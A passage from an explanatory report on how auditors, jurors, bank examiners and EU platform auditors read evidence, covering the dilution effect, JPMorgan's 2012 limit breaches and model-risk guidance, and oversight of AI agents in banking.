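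Half of the jurors read that the auditor had tested a statistical sample of the shipping transactions, and half read that the auditor had used analytics software to test all of them. The researchers also varied whether the auditor's opinion on the company's internal controls was favourable or adverse. The percentages of jurors who found the auditor negligent were as follows.

| Opinion on the controls | Auditor tested a sample | Auditor tested everything with software |
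|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 41.6% (84 of 202) | 34.3% (68 of 198) |
| Adverse | 29.4% (59 of 201) | 34.2% (68 of 199) |
| Both together | 35.5% (143 of 403) | 34.3% (136 of 397) |

Overall, the testing method made almost no difference. It seemed to matter only when the auditor had issued a clean opinion on the controls, as Barr-Pulliam and colleagues had predicted. They reasoned that an adverse opinion is a public warning, so jurors shift blame to the company's managers and to the investor who ignored it. Without that warning, they expected jurors to look more closely at how the auditor did the testing.

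The evidence for an effect on verdicts is statistically weak, however. If the testing method made no difference, two groups of about 200 would still differ by 7 percentage points or more about one time in seven. The researchers' main test compared the same groups on a finer scale of guilt, from 0 to 100, and gave a one-sided p-value of 0.030. But they first adjusted the scores for how far each juror thought the auditor had caused, foreseen and tried to prevent the failure. Jurors formed those views after reading about the testing method, so the adjustment could have hidden or created part of the difference. More than a quarter of the jurors also failed to recall either the testing method or the opinion correctly, although the researchers report similar results without them.

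The results are clearer for audit quality, which jurors who read of a favourable opinion rated 7.93 out of 10 for analytics and 7.38 for sampling. But across both opinions, jurors' ratings of how much assurance the auditor had given that the accounts were free of material error did not differ significantly (5.84 for analytics and 5.77 for sampling). Jurors apparently regarded testing everything as more careful work without concluding that it made the accounts more certain. The large audit firms describe it the same way.

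These findings are compatible with the reviewers' low ratings of analytics. Emett and colleagues designed the two procedures to provide equal assurance, so any difference in ratings was an error. In the trial transcript, the analytics covered more transactions, so the jurors may have been right to give the auditor credit for the wider coverage. Experienced auditors also know what a week of checking invoices involves and notice when software has replaced it. Jurors who have never seen an audit have little sense of that labour, but they easily understand that testing every transaction covers more than testing a portion. Neither group had to work out how much the test proved. The jurors also knew that the audit had failed and had to decide whom to blame, whereas the reviewers were grading a piece of work.

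A company that designs its records to impress one kind of reader may therefore do worse with another. "We checked every transaction" sounds reassuring to a lay reader but may suggest to an experienced reviewer that nobody opened an invoice. Presentation can also affect judgments. In *Effects of data visualizations on jurors' judgments*, jurors who saw graphics that provoked more emotion judged the auditor more negligent, but only when they considered the underlying data reliable.

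### The dilution effect

The experiments on reviewers and jurors varied how the auditor had done a test. Older research varied how much irrelevant material auditors had to read alongside the relevant facts.

The dilution effect occurs when irrelevant information weakens the influence of relevant information and makes judgements less extreme. Suppose 10% of companies of a certain kind have committed fraud, so the odds are 1 to 9. An auditor then learns something that is three times as common at fraudulent companies as at honest ones, which raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. If the auditor next learns something that is equally common at both, such as the colour of the head office, the odds are multiplied by one and the probability should stay at 25%. An auditor who lowers it to 18% has shown the dilution effect.

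Irrelevant information can weaken the effect of relevant evidence on people's judgments. Psychologists described this dilution effect in 1981, and Hackenbrack (1992) tested it on auditors in *Implications of Seemingly Irrelevant Evidence in Audit Judgment*. The auditors read a case with a relevant event that raised or lowered the risk of fraud, along with irrelevant working papers, and estimated how much the risk had changed. In a separate task, they rated relevant facts alone. Perry (2015), in *A Reexamination of the Dilution of Auditor Misstatement Risk Assessments*, explains that the auditors estimated a smaller change in risk when the irrelevant papers were present. When the relevant event pointed towards fraud, irrelevant good or bad news about the client diluted the estimates more than neutral information did.

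Hoffman and Patton (1997), in *Accountability, the dilution effect, and conservatism in auditors' fraud judgments*, gave auditors six fraud cases and told some of them that they might have to defend their estimates of fraud risk before a panel of experienced auditors. The others remained anonymous. Both groups gave lower estimates when a case included irrelevant facts, which is known as the dilution effect. The accountable auditors gave higher estimates in general. This offset the dilution in these cases, but it would not help an auditor tell a risky client from a safe one.

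Glover (1997), in *The influence of time pressure and accountability on auditors' processing*, gave auditors eight short cases containing only relevant facts about the money customers owed a company. The auditors then read a long case that repeated the facts of one short case and added irrelevant material. Their estimates of the risk of error became more moderate, an effect called dilution. Accountability made no significant difference to dilution, but time pressure reduced it. Glover suggests that auditors under time pressure filtered out the irrelevant material.

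Other evidence on accountability is mixed. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, found that it made dilution worse in a psychology experiment, because people who expected to explain themselves tried to use everything they had read. Favere-Marchesi and Pincus, in *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence*, found that accountability also affected how often dilution occurred among internal auditors and how large it was. Time pressure is not a dependable remedy either. Hurried readers may skip important information along with the unimportant, and Perry cites several studies in which time pressure made auditors less effective at finding errors.

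Experience seems to help auditors disregard irrelevant information. Auditors in the experiments by Hackenbrack and by Hoffman and Patton averaged no more than three and a half years in the job. Shelton (1999), in *The Effect of Experience on the Use of Irrelevant Evidence*, compared how audit seniors and more experienced managers and partners judged whether a company was likely to stay in business. Irrelevant information diluted the seniors' judgements but did not significantly change those of the managers and partners.

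### How large is the effect, and is it an error?

*Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier, 2017) measured dilution among 108 graduate auditing students in Norway, 70 of whom were also practising auditors. Participants read three facts that suggested fraud and estimated its likelihood. They then read three more facts, which the researchers had chosen as uninformative about fraud, and estimated again. Some gave a probability, and others gave a frequency, meaning the number of fraudulent companies out of a group.

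Three pieces of irrelevant good news lowered the estimated probability of fraud by 25 percentage points on average, but by only 8 points in the frequency format. The large drop is worrying because, as Eilifsen and colleagues point out, a manager who is hiding fraud has an incentive to supply the auditor with good news. Their remedy is easy to apply, since it changes only the form of the question. But irrelevant bad news raised the frequency estimates by about 5 points instead of diluting them, as though participants had taken it as further evidence of fraud.

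The added facts may have been informative. Before the experiment, Eilifsen and colleagues asked seven experienced audit managers to classify 41 possible facts, and there were only five that all seven considered relevant to fraud. Four thought it relevant that a company's management had tried to excuse improper accounting as immaterial, and the other three did not. When the researchers kept only the 63 participants who agreed that all three added facts were uninformative, the difference between the formats was no longer significant on the main measure, although it remained on a second measure that ignored the direction of the change.

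A less extreme judgement can also be more accurate. From the background rate of fraud in the case, the researchers calculated that the probability of fraud was about 8%. Participants' first answers in the probability format were on average 54 points away from that, so most must have been far too high by this measure, and good news would have brought them closer. However, the calculation left out the three suspicious facts, so the right answer was probably above 8%. These figures therefore don't show how much of the 25-point drop was a mistake.

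A more basic objection to the dilution experiments is that the laboratory setting produces the effect. People rarely mention irrelevant facts in ordinary conversation, so participants may reasonably assume that the researcher included every fact for a purpose. Eilifsen and colleagues reject this explanation for auditors, who sort relevant from irrelevant evidence every day. It might still apply when a company selects documents for its auditor, because the auditor may assume that the company had a reason for including each one. It seems less likely to apply to a raw log, because nobody selected the entries.

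Attempts to replicate the dilution effect have had mixed results. Perry tested 149 auditors and other accounting professionals and found that irrelevant information lowered their high risk estimates and raised their low ones, as predicted. In *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) asked 796 people to predict students' grades, following a plan published in advance, and did not find the basic effect. Predicting grades differs greatly from auditing, but this test was larger and stricter than most. Dilution probably affects auditors, especially junior staff, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

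If the effect is real, it adds to the problem of finding one important line in a log of 5,000. The auditors in these experiments had the relevant facts in front of them and still gave them too little weight. A search tool that finds the line would not fix that, unless it also removed the irrelevant lines around it. But three surplus facts in a short case are a poor guide to thousands of tool calls in an AI agent's trace, which an auditor might simply stop reading. (Researchers have tested how people read such traces directly, in separate user studies.)

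### Evidence that comes from an AI system

Auditors also treat evidence differently depending on whether a person or an AI system produced it. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's estimate of a hard-to-measure value. Some auditors were told that the evidence came from a human specialist, and others that it came from their own firm's AI system. Those told it came from the AI system proposed smaller corrections to the client's estimate, particularly when the client had based it on relatively objective inputs. Psychologists call this tendency to discount a computer's advice algorithm aversion. In an audit it favours the client, whose estimate is corrected less when the auditor distrusts the AI system.

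Jurors may share the aversion. Olvera, Kipp and colleagues (2020) studied cases where analytics had flagged a large number of exceptions and someone had to choose which to follow up. Jurors judged the auditor more negligent when an AI system chose than when members of the audit team did. In the jury experiment by Barr-Pulliam and colleagues, by contrast, software that tested every transaction improved the auditor's standing. Jurors may be comfortable with software that follows a rule but less comfortable with software that decides what people will look at. If so, they would be less comfortable with an auditor who uses a model reader, an AI model that reads records, to choose which parts of a trace deserve attention.

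Both studies predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and auditors and jurors have had far more experience of AI since then. They may now discount evidence from AI less, or trust it too much. Discounting it is a mistake only if the AI system is as reliable as the person it replaces, which an auditor in a real case would have to establish.

Auditors can neglect a warning from software for reasons other than distrust of AI. In *Inheriting vs. Developing Audit Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, Li, Brazel and colleagues gave auditors an analytics test that had found a sign of fraud. Auditors who had inherited the test from colleagues were less likely to follow up the warning than those who had helped develop it, which Li and colleagues attribute to a weaker sense of ownership. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports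 that a low-cost intervention significantly improved the performance of auditors who had inherited the test. An outside auditor of an AI agent will often be in the same position, reading alerts from rules that the agent's vendor wrote.

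## Bank examinations: JPMorgan's 2012 limit breaches and the model-risk guidance

Bank examiners regularly read alerts from rules they did not write. A bank sets its own limits on how much risk its traders may take, its software flags breaches, and the bank reports them to its supervisor. In early 2012 JPMorgan Chase sent timely breach reports to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, but the OCC did not react. The reports concerned a group of trades that lost at least $6.2 billion that year, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

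### What a bank examiner does

Bank examiners work for government agencies and check whether banks operate safely and lawfully. An examination can take a team of up to a dozen people six to twelve weeks (Systemic Risk Centre, 2025). The team requests information, follows up with the bank to understand it, and must support its assessments with written analysis. At the largest banks, examiners are present all year.

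Examiners report their findings to the bank's managers and directors rather than publishing an opinion as auditors do. The findings usually stay confidential, so customers and investors may never hear of a weak control. After the JPMorgan losses, the OCC issued six supervisory letters in 2012 with 20 "Matters Requiring Attention", which are problems the bank had to correct. It followed them with a cease-and-desist order in January 2013. The OCC also reviewed its own mistakes in a confidential report, which outsiders know about because the Senate subcommittee obtained it.

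Continuing access also changes how the examiner reads. An auditor opens a log to test a claim, but an examiner receives standard reports every month and has to notice when something in them needs to be questioned.

### The portfolio and its limits

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank did not need for lending. From 2006 it also traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. The bank described this portfolio as a hedge against its other credit risks but could not produce documents showing what it hedged. The face value of the contracts, after offsetting opposite positions, grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011 and reached $157 billion by the end of March 2012.

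The CIO tracked its risk with five measures, each with a limit or a warning level. The best known is value-at-risk, or VaR, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. If the VaR is $100 million at 95% confidence, the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on about one trading day in twenty. Two others estimated how much the portfolio would lose if markets came to see corporate debt as riskier. The fourth estimated losses in a crisis, and the fifth tracked actual losses over a set period.

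The portfolio breached all five in the first three months of 2012. Between 1 January and 30 April, the CIO's limits and warning levels were exceeded more than 330 times, about four times per trading day. On one of the credit measures, the portfolio stood at twice its limit in January, 3.7 times in early February and more than eleven times by mid-April. The size of a breach is a better guide to its seriousness than the number of breaches.

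In February another risk model projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, very close to the eventual loss. CIO staff dismissed the projection as "garbage". One good forecast does not prove that a model is sound, but the five other measures also indicated high risk. JPMorgan's managers saw the breach reports too, and chief executive Jamie Dimon received notice of a VaR breach in January. The managers mostly ignored the breaches or raised the limits.

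### The model that halved the risk

The January breach involved both the CIO's own VaR limit and the bank-wide limit. CIO analysts argued that the existing VaR model overstated the risk, and late that month the bank hurriedly adopted a new one without the OCC approval it should have obtained. The new model immediately cut the portfolio's VaR by 50%, which ended the breach, and the traders kept buying.

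The new model ran on spreadsheets into which staff entered data by hand. One formula contained an error that lowered the VaR, as Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported from the bank's own investigation. JPMorgan's task force said the formula should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided the change by their sum. If a rate rises from 1.0% to 1.2%, the correct calculation is 0.2 ÷ 1.1, or about 18%, but the spreadsheet calculated 0.2 ÷ 2.2, or about 9%. Since the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the error halved every change the formula calculated and made markets look less volatile than they were. The task force could not establish how much of the fall in VaR came from this error. The bank went back to the old model on 10 May.

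The single VaR figure was easy to read but badly misleading. In April the bank reported a first-quarter VaR for the CIO of $67 million, only $3 million more than in the previous quarter, without disclosing that it had changed the model. An investor comparing the two figures would probably have concluded that the CIO's positions had hardly changed, when in fact its derivatives portfolio had tripled. In May the bank recalculated the figure with the old model and got $129 million.

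### What reached the OCC

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed what the OCC had received and what it did with it.

| Information | Did the OCC receive it? | What the OCC did |
|---|---|---|
| Eight breaches of stress limits in the first half of 2011 | Yes, in risk reports | Did not follow up |
| The portfolio's growth from $4 billion to $51 billion in 2011 | No | Could not act on it |
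| A gain of about $400 million from a credit bet in late 2011 | Yes | Did not ask what trading had produced it |
| The limit breaches of January to April 2012 | Yes, promptly, in standard risk reports | Asked no questions |
| The new VaR model, with a projected 44% fall in VaR | Yes, in advance | Raised no concerns |
| CIO performance data normally in the standard reports | Missing in February and March 2012 | Did not notice |
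| A new CIO management report | Not on time | Did not request it until after press stories on 6 April |

The first explicit mention of the portfolio that the OCC could find was in a routine VaR report dated 27 January 2012. At a meeting around the same time, the CIO told the OCC that it planned to shrink the portfolio. When newspapers exposed the trades in April, the OCC asked for more information and received limited data and broad reassurances. By the end of the month, it considered the matter closed. It did not learn how serious the problem was until May, a few days before the bank disclosed a $2 billion loss.

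Several things help explain why the OCC did not act. For most of the portfolio's life, the OCC did not know about its risks, so a breach report would have looked like a problem in a unit that mainly held conservative investments. The OCC's review concluded that it had improperly let JPMorgan submit combined performance figures, which obscured the CIO's derivatives trading. The bank's reassurances probably also mattered. But none of this explains why nobody asked how a unit in breach of its limit could cut its measured risk by 44% with a new model. The simplest explanation is that nobody studied the reports. The Subcommittee found no evidence that the OCC reviewed them when they arrived.

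The missing reports would have been the easiest problem to catch, because checking for them requires only a list of expected reports and their due dates, not knowledge of derivatives.

### The record, the readers and the incentives

The faulty VaR and the combined figures were failures in the record itself, and so were the CIO's understated losses. Dealers quote a range of prices for credit derivatives, and the CIO had normally valued its contracts near the middle of that range. From late January it chose more favourable prices. A junior trader's spreadsheet showed that by 16 March the CIO had reported losses of $161 million on the portfolio for the year, whereas midpoint prices would have shown $593 million.

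Independent records contradicted the CIO's prices. The firms on the other side of the trades valued the same contracts differently, and their collateral disputes with the CIO peaked at $690 million. JPMorgan's investment bank also valued identical contracts differently. Even so, JPMorgan's controller reviewed the CIO's prices in May and generally upheld them as "consistent with industry practices". The prices alone could not show whether the traders had acted in good faith. The bank changed its position after investigators listened to recorded phone calls in which the traders disparaged their own prices, and in July it added $660 million to the first-quarter losses. British rules required the bank to record those calls, so this evidence did not depend on the traders' cooperation.

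The incentives made the records worse. Favourable prices made the traders' results look better, the new VaR model let them take more risk, and lower risk figures could reduce the capital that the bank had to hold. A CIO analyst who pressed for a way of sorting trades to minimise one of those figures was warned not to write about it in emails. JPMorgan's task force found that some risk managers in the CIO did not feel independent enough to challenge the office's practices. The bank conceded in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) that the CIO's judgement, execution and escalation "were poor".

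Better records alone would not have been enough, because the OCC already had the breach reports and did nothing with them. The reports would have given a careful reader good reason to start asking questions in January, but they did not contain the answers, and the bank was slow to provide anything more. Even in May, during an intensive inquiry, it delayed its answers and sometimes gave incorrect ones.

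More hours of examination alone would not solve the problem either. US Federal Reserve staff spent more than 20,000 hours supervising Silicon Valley Bank in 2022, about a year of full-time work for ten people, and the bank failed in March 2023. *Reimagining the bank examination process* (2025), by the consultancy PwC, summarises the Federal Reserve's review, which found that staff did not escalate their response as the bank's risks grew. PwC adds that process and documentation absorbed much of the effort.

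### A breach log as evidence

The 330 breaches are good evidence that JPMorgan measured its risks and recorded the results, but also that the limits did not restrain its traders. A log with no breaches would not have proved that the limits worked, since managers can set limits so high that nobody reaches them.

How a breach ends is often more informative than the breach itself. Suppose a portfolio has a VaR of $110 million and a limit of $100 million. The breach could end in any of these ways:

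| What happened | New VaR | New limit | Status in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders sold some positions | $90 million | $100 million | Within limit |
| Managers raised the limit | $110 million | $120 million | Within limit |
| Analysts switched to a model that halves the VaR | $55 million | $100 million | Within limit |

A breach can end because traders sell or because the bank changes the model or the limit, but only selling reduces the risk. After JPMorgan changed its model, the traders could almost double their positions before the log showed another breach. An examiner who sees only the status column cannot tell why a breach ended. Three short columns recording the model version, any change to the limit and the name of whoever approved it would solve most of the problem. A log of payments that a spending rule blocked an AI agent from making has the same weakness. Fewer blocks in June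 than in May could mean that the agent has improved or that someone has loosened the rule.

The Senate subcommittee recommended that regulators investigate limit breaches and look into any new model that substantially lowers a bank's measured risk.

### What a bank should be able to show about a model

The Federal Reserve and the OCC had issued guidance on such models in April 2011, less than ten months before the CIO adopted its new VaR model. Bankers know this guidance by the Federal Reserve's reference number, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The revision kept the main ideas of SR 11-7.

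Both documents describe validation, which means checking that a model works as intended and finding its limits. Part of validation is assessing conceptual soundness, which covers whether the design, assumptions and data make sense and whether the developers tested what they built. A validator who recalculated a few lines of the CIO's spreadsheet by hand would have found the wrong divisor.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened. For VaR, this means counting the days on which losses exceeded the estimate. At 95% confidence, that should happen on about 3 of the roughly 60 trading days in a quarter. If the model reports half the true VaR and daily results follow a bell curve, it will happen on about 12, and a validator would probably notice within a month or two.

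But this test relies on honest figures for the losses. On 23 March the CIO's head trader estimated that the portfolio had lost about $300 million even at the most favourable prices, but the reported loss for the day was $12 million. The reported loss would not have counted against a VaR of $67 million. When the same unit produces both the forecasts and the results, agreement between them is weak evidence that the model works. A validator would have needed prices from the investment bank or the trading partners.

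Validation continues after a bank starts using a model, because products, markets and portfolios change. A bank that triples a portfolio in three months has an obvious reason to check the model again.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find a model's faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get something changed. A JPMorgan review group found that the CIO's VaR calculations were error-prone, but the bank adopted the model anyway, so the group had the expertise but not the influence. According to the Senate report, as quoted in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, the man who developed the model also operated it, at the request of the portfolio's manager. The OCC later called the way the bank put the model into use "shocking".

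An examiner therefore needs more than a signed validation report. A list of the faults validators found, and what the bank did about each, would be much better evidence of effective challenge. If the validators never delayed or changed a model, either the models were unusually good or the challenge was weak.

### What changed in April 2026

| | 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) | 2026 guidance (SR 26-2) |
|---|---|---|
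| Banks | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets, plus smaller banks with unusually heavy exposure to model risk |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for people unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works, its limits and its main assumptions | Adequate documentation helps with continuity and with tracking recommendations, responses and exceptions |
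| Failure to follow the guidance | Examiners could raise it with the bank | No supervisory criticism for this alone |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

Under the 2026 guidance, regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the model-risk booklet from the agency's handbook for examiners.

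The change to documentation matters most to an outside reader. Under the 2011 wording, an examiner could test the file by giving it to a colleague who had never seen the model and asking how the model worked. The documentation section of the new guidance has no such test. A bank may still write files that outsiders can follow, but if it does not, an examiner has less guidance to cite.

Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, welcomed the revision, thanking the agencies for "necessary, practical and actionable updates" and noting that the old guidance predated major advances in technology, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) describes the new approach as based on materiality, meaning that a bank should give most scrutiny to the models that matter most to its business. This could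 help examiners too. Some experiments on auditors suggest that people give relevant facts less weight when irrelevant ones surround them. If so, including a file on every minor model could lead examiners to give too little weight to the facts that matter.

Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged regulators in October 2026 to scrap a wider set of recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks. The JPMorgan case shows why early criticism is useful. In January 2012, an examiner could have objected to the hurried adoption of a poorly tested model before most of the losses occurred. Under the new guidance, the examiner would have to argue that the adoption was unsafe or unlawful, which is harder when the only evidence is an inadequate validation. However, the OCC had stronger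 power to object in 2012 and did not use it in time. The $30 billion threshold would have made no difference, because JPMorgan had $2.4 trillion in assets.

### What examiners use for AI agents

The agencies left generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI out of the guidance because they considered both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules, but it would cover a statistical model such as the CIO's even if the model ran on a spreadsheet. If a bank used an AI agent to prepare payments, a statistical model to score them for fraud, and simple software to block unapproved payments, the guidance would cover only the statistical model.

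American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers have to sort out many concerns about AI agents by themselves. A more sympathetic American Banker article, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework and that banks' existing duties to manage risk still apply. The agencies likewise state in the guidance that a bank's general risk management should determine the controls on tools the guidance does not cover. Harker (2026) also argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

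By June 2026, OCC and Federal Reserve examiners were asking about AI in every routine examination, mostly to gather facts, according to a Reuters report summarised by Tolomia (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September, Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

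The most detailed federal document is a framework that the OCC (2026) gave its examiners on 4 November. It applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Following an executive order, it uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI. Examiners are to consider the consequences of a failure before the sophistication of the technology. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The framework has sixteen components, including testing, documentation and auditability, and independent challenge.

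The law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework creates no enforceable requirements or supervisory expectations for banks. The firm's summary mostly describes what a bank "may" do, such as documenting an agent's purpose, the systems it can access, and when a person has to review its actions.

The framework also distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. A human in the loop approves an action before it happens, while a human on the loop monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. An approval log is some evidence of the first kind, but it cannot show how carefully anyone reviewed the action. For the second, an examiner would want to see alerts followed by interventions, or a drill in which someone stopped the agent in time. JPMorgan's managers received alerts about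 the CIO throughout early 2012, so a log of alerts sent would have wrongly suggested that their monitoring was excellent.

In April 2026 the agencies also promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. In July, CRA still described the request as planned, and there was no sign of it by early December. In September the agencies opened a separate consultation on how banks manage the risks of outside suppliers (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026), and in November they extended the comment period. Its outcome could affect what records a bank can obtain from the vendor of an AI agent.

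## Legally required algorithm audits: EU platforms and New York hiring tools

Two recent laws require companies to publish audits of their algorithms, whereas bank examiners usually keep their findings confidential. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to pay for a yearly audit and publish the report, which can run to 350 pages. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that screen applicants with automated tools to publish a short summary of a bias audit. The summary focuses on a single ratio.

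### What the EU requires

The DSA's audit duty applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, an independent auditor must assess each one's compliance with the Act to "a reasonable level of assurance" (*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, 2024), the higher of the two levels accountants use. The audited obligations range from having a contact point for users to assessing "systemic risks", such as the service's effects on children, public health or civic debate.

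For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is anything other than positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company then has three months to publish the report, according to the official summary on EUR-Lex. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets more detailed rules and requires auditors to test algorithms at least where they have "reasonable doubts" about compliance.

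The first reports, which companies published in late 2024, ranged from 109 to 350 pages and totaled almost 3,000, by Deloitte's count. X (2025) published an 86-page report a year later. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call the audits and the companies' own risk assessments "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". They built an AI search tool to help people use them. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found the first reports fairly easy to get through, mainly because they are repetitive.

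Companies were still publishing third-round audit reports at the start of December 2026, so the second round is the latest with a full count. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 platforms and search engines, including some that KPMG audits.

| Opinion on individual obligations | Reports of 2024 | Reports of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
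| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Although most of these opinions were positive, 19 of the 23 services received a negative opinion overall. One failed obligation is usually enough to make the overall opinion negative, so that opinion hardly distinguishes a platform with one late notice from one with twenty serious failures. The audit report Google (2025) published for its Play store is more helpful because it separates partial compliance from non-compliance and marks the faults Google has already fixed.

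The fall in negative opinions is also hard to interpret. The percentages in each column add up to 100, so they leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If a platform fails 11 of 100 obligations and the next year its auditor withholds a conclusion on six of those, the share of negative opinions drops from 11% to about 5% (5 of 94), even if the platform has changed nothing. KPMG's figures don't show how much of the fall happened this way, but something similar happened at X.

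### One obligation at X

Article 34(2) requires a platform to consider how its recommender systems (the software that chooses which posts or videos each user sees), content moderation, advertising and use of data affect the risks it creates. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, rarely spelled out its criteria, but for this requirement the law's list could serve as a criterion.

Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports FTI's finding that X's risk assessment had not properly assessed the influence of the factors on the list. X told FTI that it had assessed its data-related risks separately, but did not provide the document. X also has a policy of leaving up more borderline posts while showing them to fewer people. It had counted this policy only as a way of reducing risk, and FTI expected it to also consider whether leaving the posts up added to the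 risk.

FTI reached a negative conclusion on Article 34(2). A regulator could safely infer that X's risk assessment was incomplete and would know which missing document to request. But the finding does not show that X's recommender system harmed anyone, because FTI was judging the assessment rather than the system.

FTI reached no conclusion on Article 34(3), which requires platforms to keep the supporting documents for at least three years. FTI could see for itself what X's assessment left out, and it knew that X had failed to produce a document. But to decide whether X had kept every supporting document, FTI would have needed to know which documents had once existed, and it could not verify that.

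X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It said that the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, was already investigating it, that the scope of the obligations was unclear, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. X then hired a different auditor, BDO, which gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation. By KPMG's count, X received no negative opinions on individual obligations in the second round, but the overall opinion was still negative because of the number of investigations. A reader who compared only the counts would think X had fixed its risk assessment.

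### Why auditors withhold conclusions

BDO was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body whose members also include EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group argues that auditors should often withhold a conclusion while the Commission is investigating, because the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also worry about liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

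Holznagel replies that nothing in Article 37 allows an auditor to skip an obligation for this reason. He also points out that in the first round EY withheld conclusions on 14 of Facebook's obligations while reporting that the company had cooperated fully. His argument seems stronger insofar as reasonable assurance never meant certainty, since somebody else may always have better evidence than the auditor. The worry about liability is more understandable, but an auditor could still publish its tests and their results for those obligations and withhold only the opinion. The regulator would then learn more about the subjects it cares about most, on which the audits currently provide the least information.

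### How auditors tested recommender systems

Auditors can test a platform's controls, such as its procedure for approving changes to an algorithm, or test the outcome directly, which accountants call substantive testing. KPMG found that no auditor in the second round relied on controls alone for recommender systems. No second-round opinion on these systems was negative, compared with 13% to 25% in the first round, depending on the obligation.

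These opinions concern two narrow obligations. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. In the first round, EY inspected YouTube's documentation and code and determined that the parameters matched those on YouTube's public information pages. This checks a technical record against a public statement, but it gives little idea of what users see. Suppose two video services both rank by watch time, likes and recency, but one gives watch time 90% of the weight and the other gives recency 90%. Both could publish the same accurate list of parameters, yet their users would get very different feeds. KPMG reports that many platforms still give too little detail about the weights.

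Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Campaign groups complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep users on this feed after they had chosen it. An auditor could test the complaint in a few minutes by choosing the option, then closing and reopening the app. Holznagel found no mention of the problem in EY's reports. He thinks EY missed the problem because it had never worked out what the law required of such an option.

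EY generally copied the text of the law as its criterion and added any definitions the company had. Its contract with Meta, which owns Facebook, ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, and EY stated that Meta was responsible for defining ambiguous terms. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. Facebook's definition started at seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. An auditor who accepted the company's definition could have reached the same opinion if Facebook had chosen fifty violations.

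EY has some support in the Delegated Regulation, which tells auditors to define their criteria using information that includes the company's own benchmarks. Holznagel interprets this as permission to use the company's measurements, but not its reading of the law. Without that limit, he argues, the auditor only tests whether the company complies with its own interpretation of the law. FTI took a different approach to X's terms and conditions, which the DSA requires to be clear. It ran readability tests and disclosed its benchmark, so a regulator who disagrees with the benchmark can at least see what it was.

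In its YouTube report, EY stated that it gave no opinion or assurance about how YouTube designs, runs and monitors its algorithms. It explained that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's report on LinkedIn included similar statements. Holznagel considers these doubts a reason to test the algorithms rather than withhold an opinion.

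### What a regulator can learn from the EU reports

The auditors' results on systemic risk in the second round show which questions they found easy. The percentages are KPMG's.

| Obligation | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34(1): identify and assess the risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
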